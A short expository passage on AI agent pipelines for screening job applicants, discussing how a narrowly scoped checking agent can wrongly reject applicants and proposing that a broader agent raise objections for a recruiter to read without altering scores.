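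Narrowing an agent's remit can lead to wrongful rejections. A broad agent might notice that an unfamiliar foreign certificate meets the requirement, while a fixed form has no field for it and a date check rejects the applicant. The narrow checking agent in the original pipeline failed similarly because nobody had arranged for it to receive the scan. A provider can reduce this risk by letting the broad agent raise objections that a recruiter must read, but not lower anyone's score.
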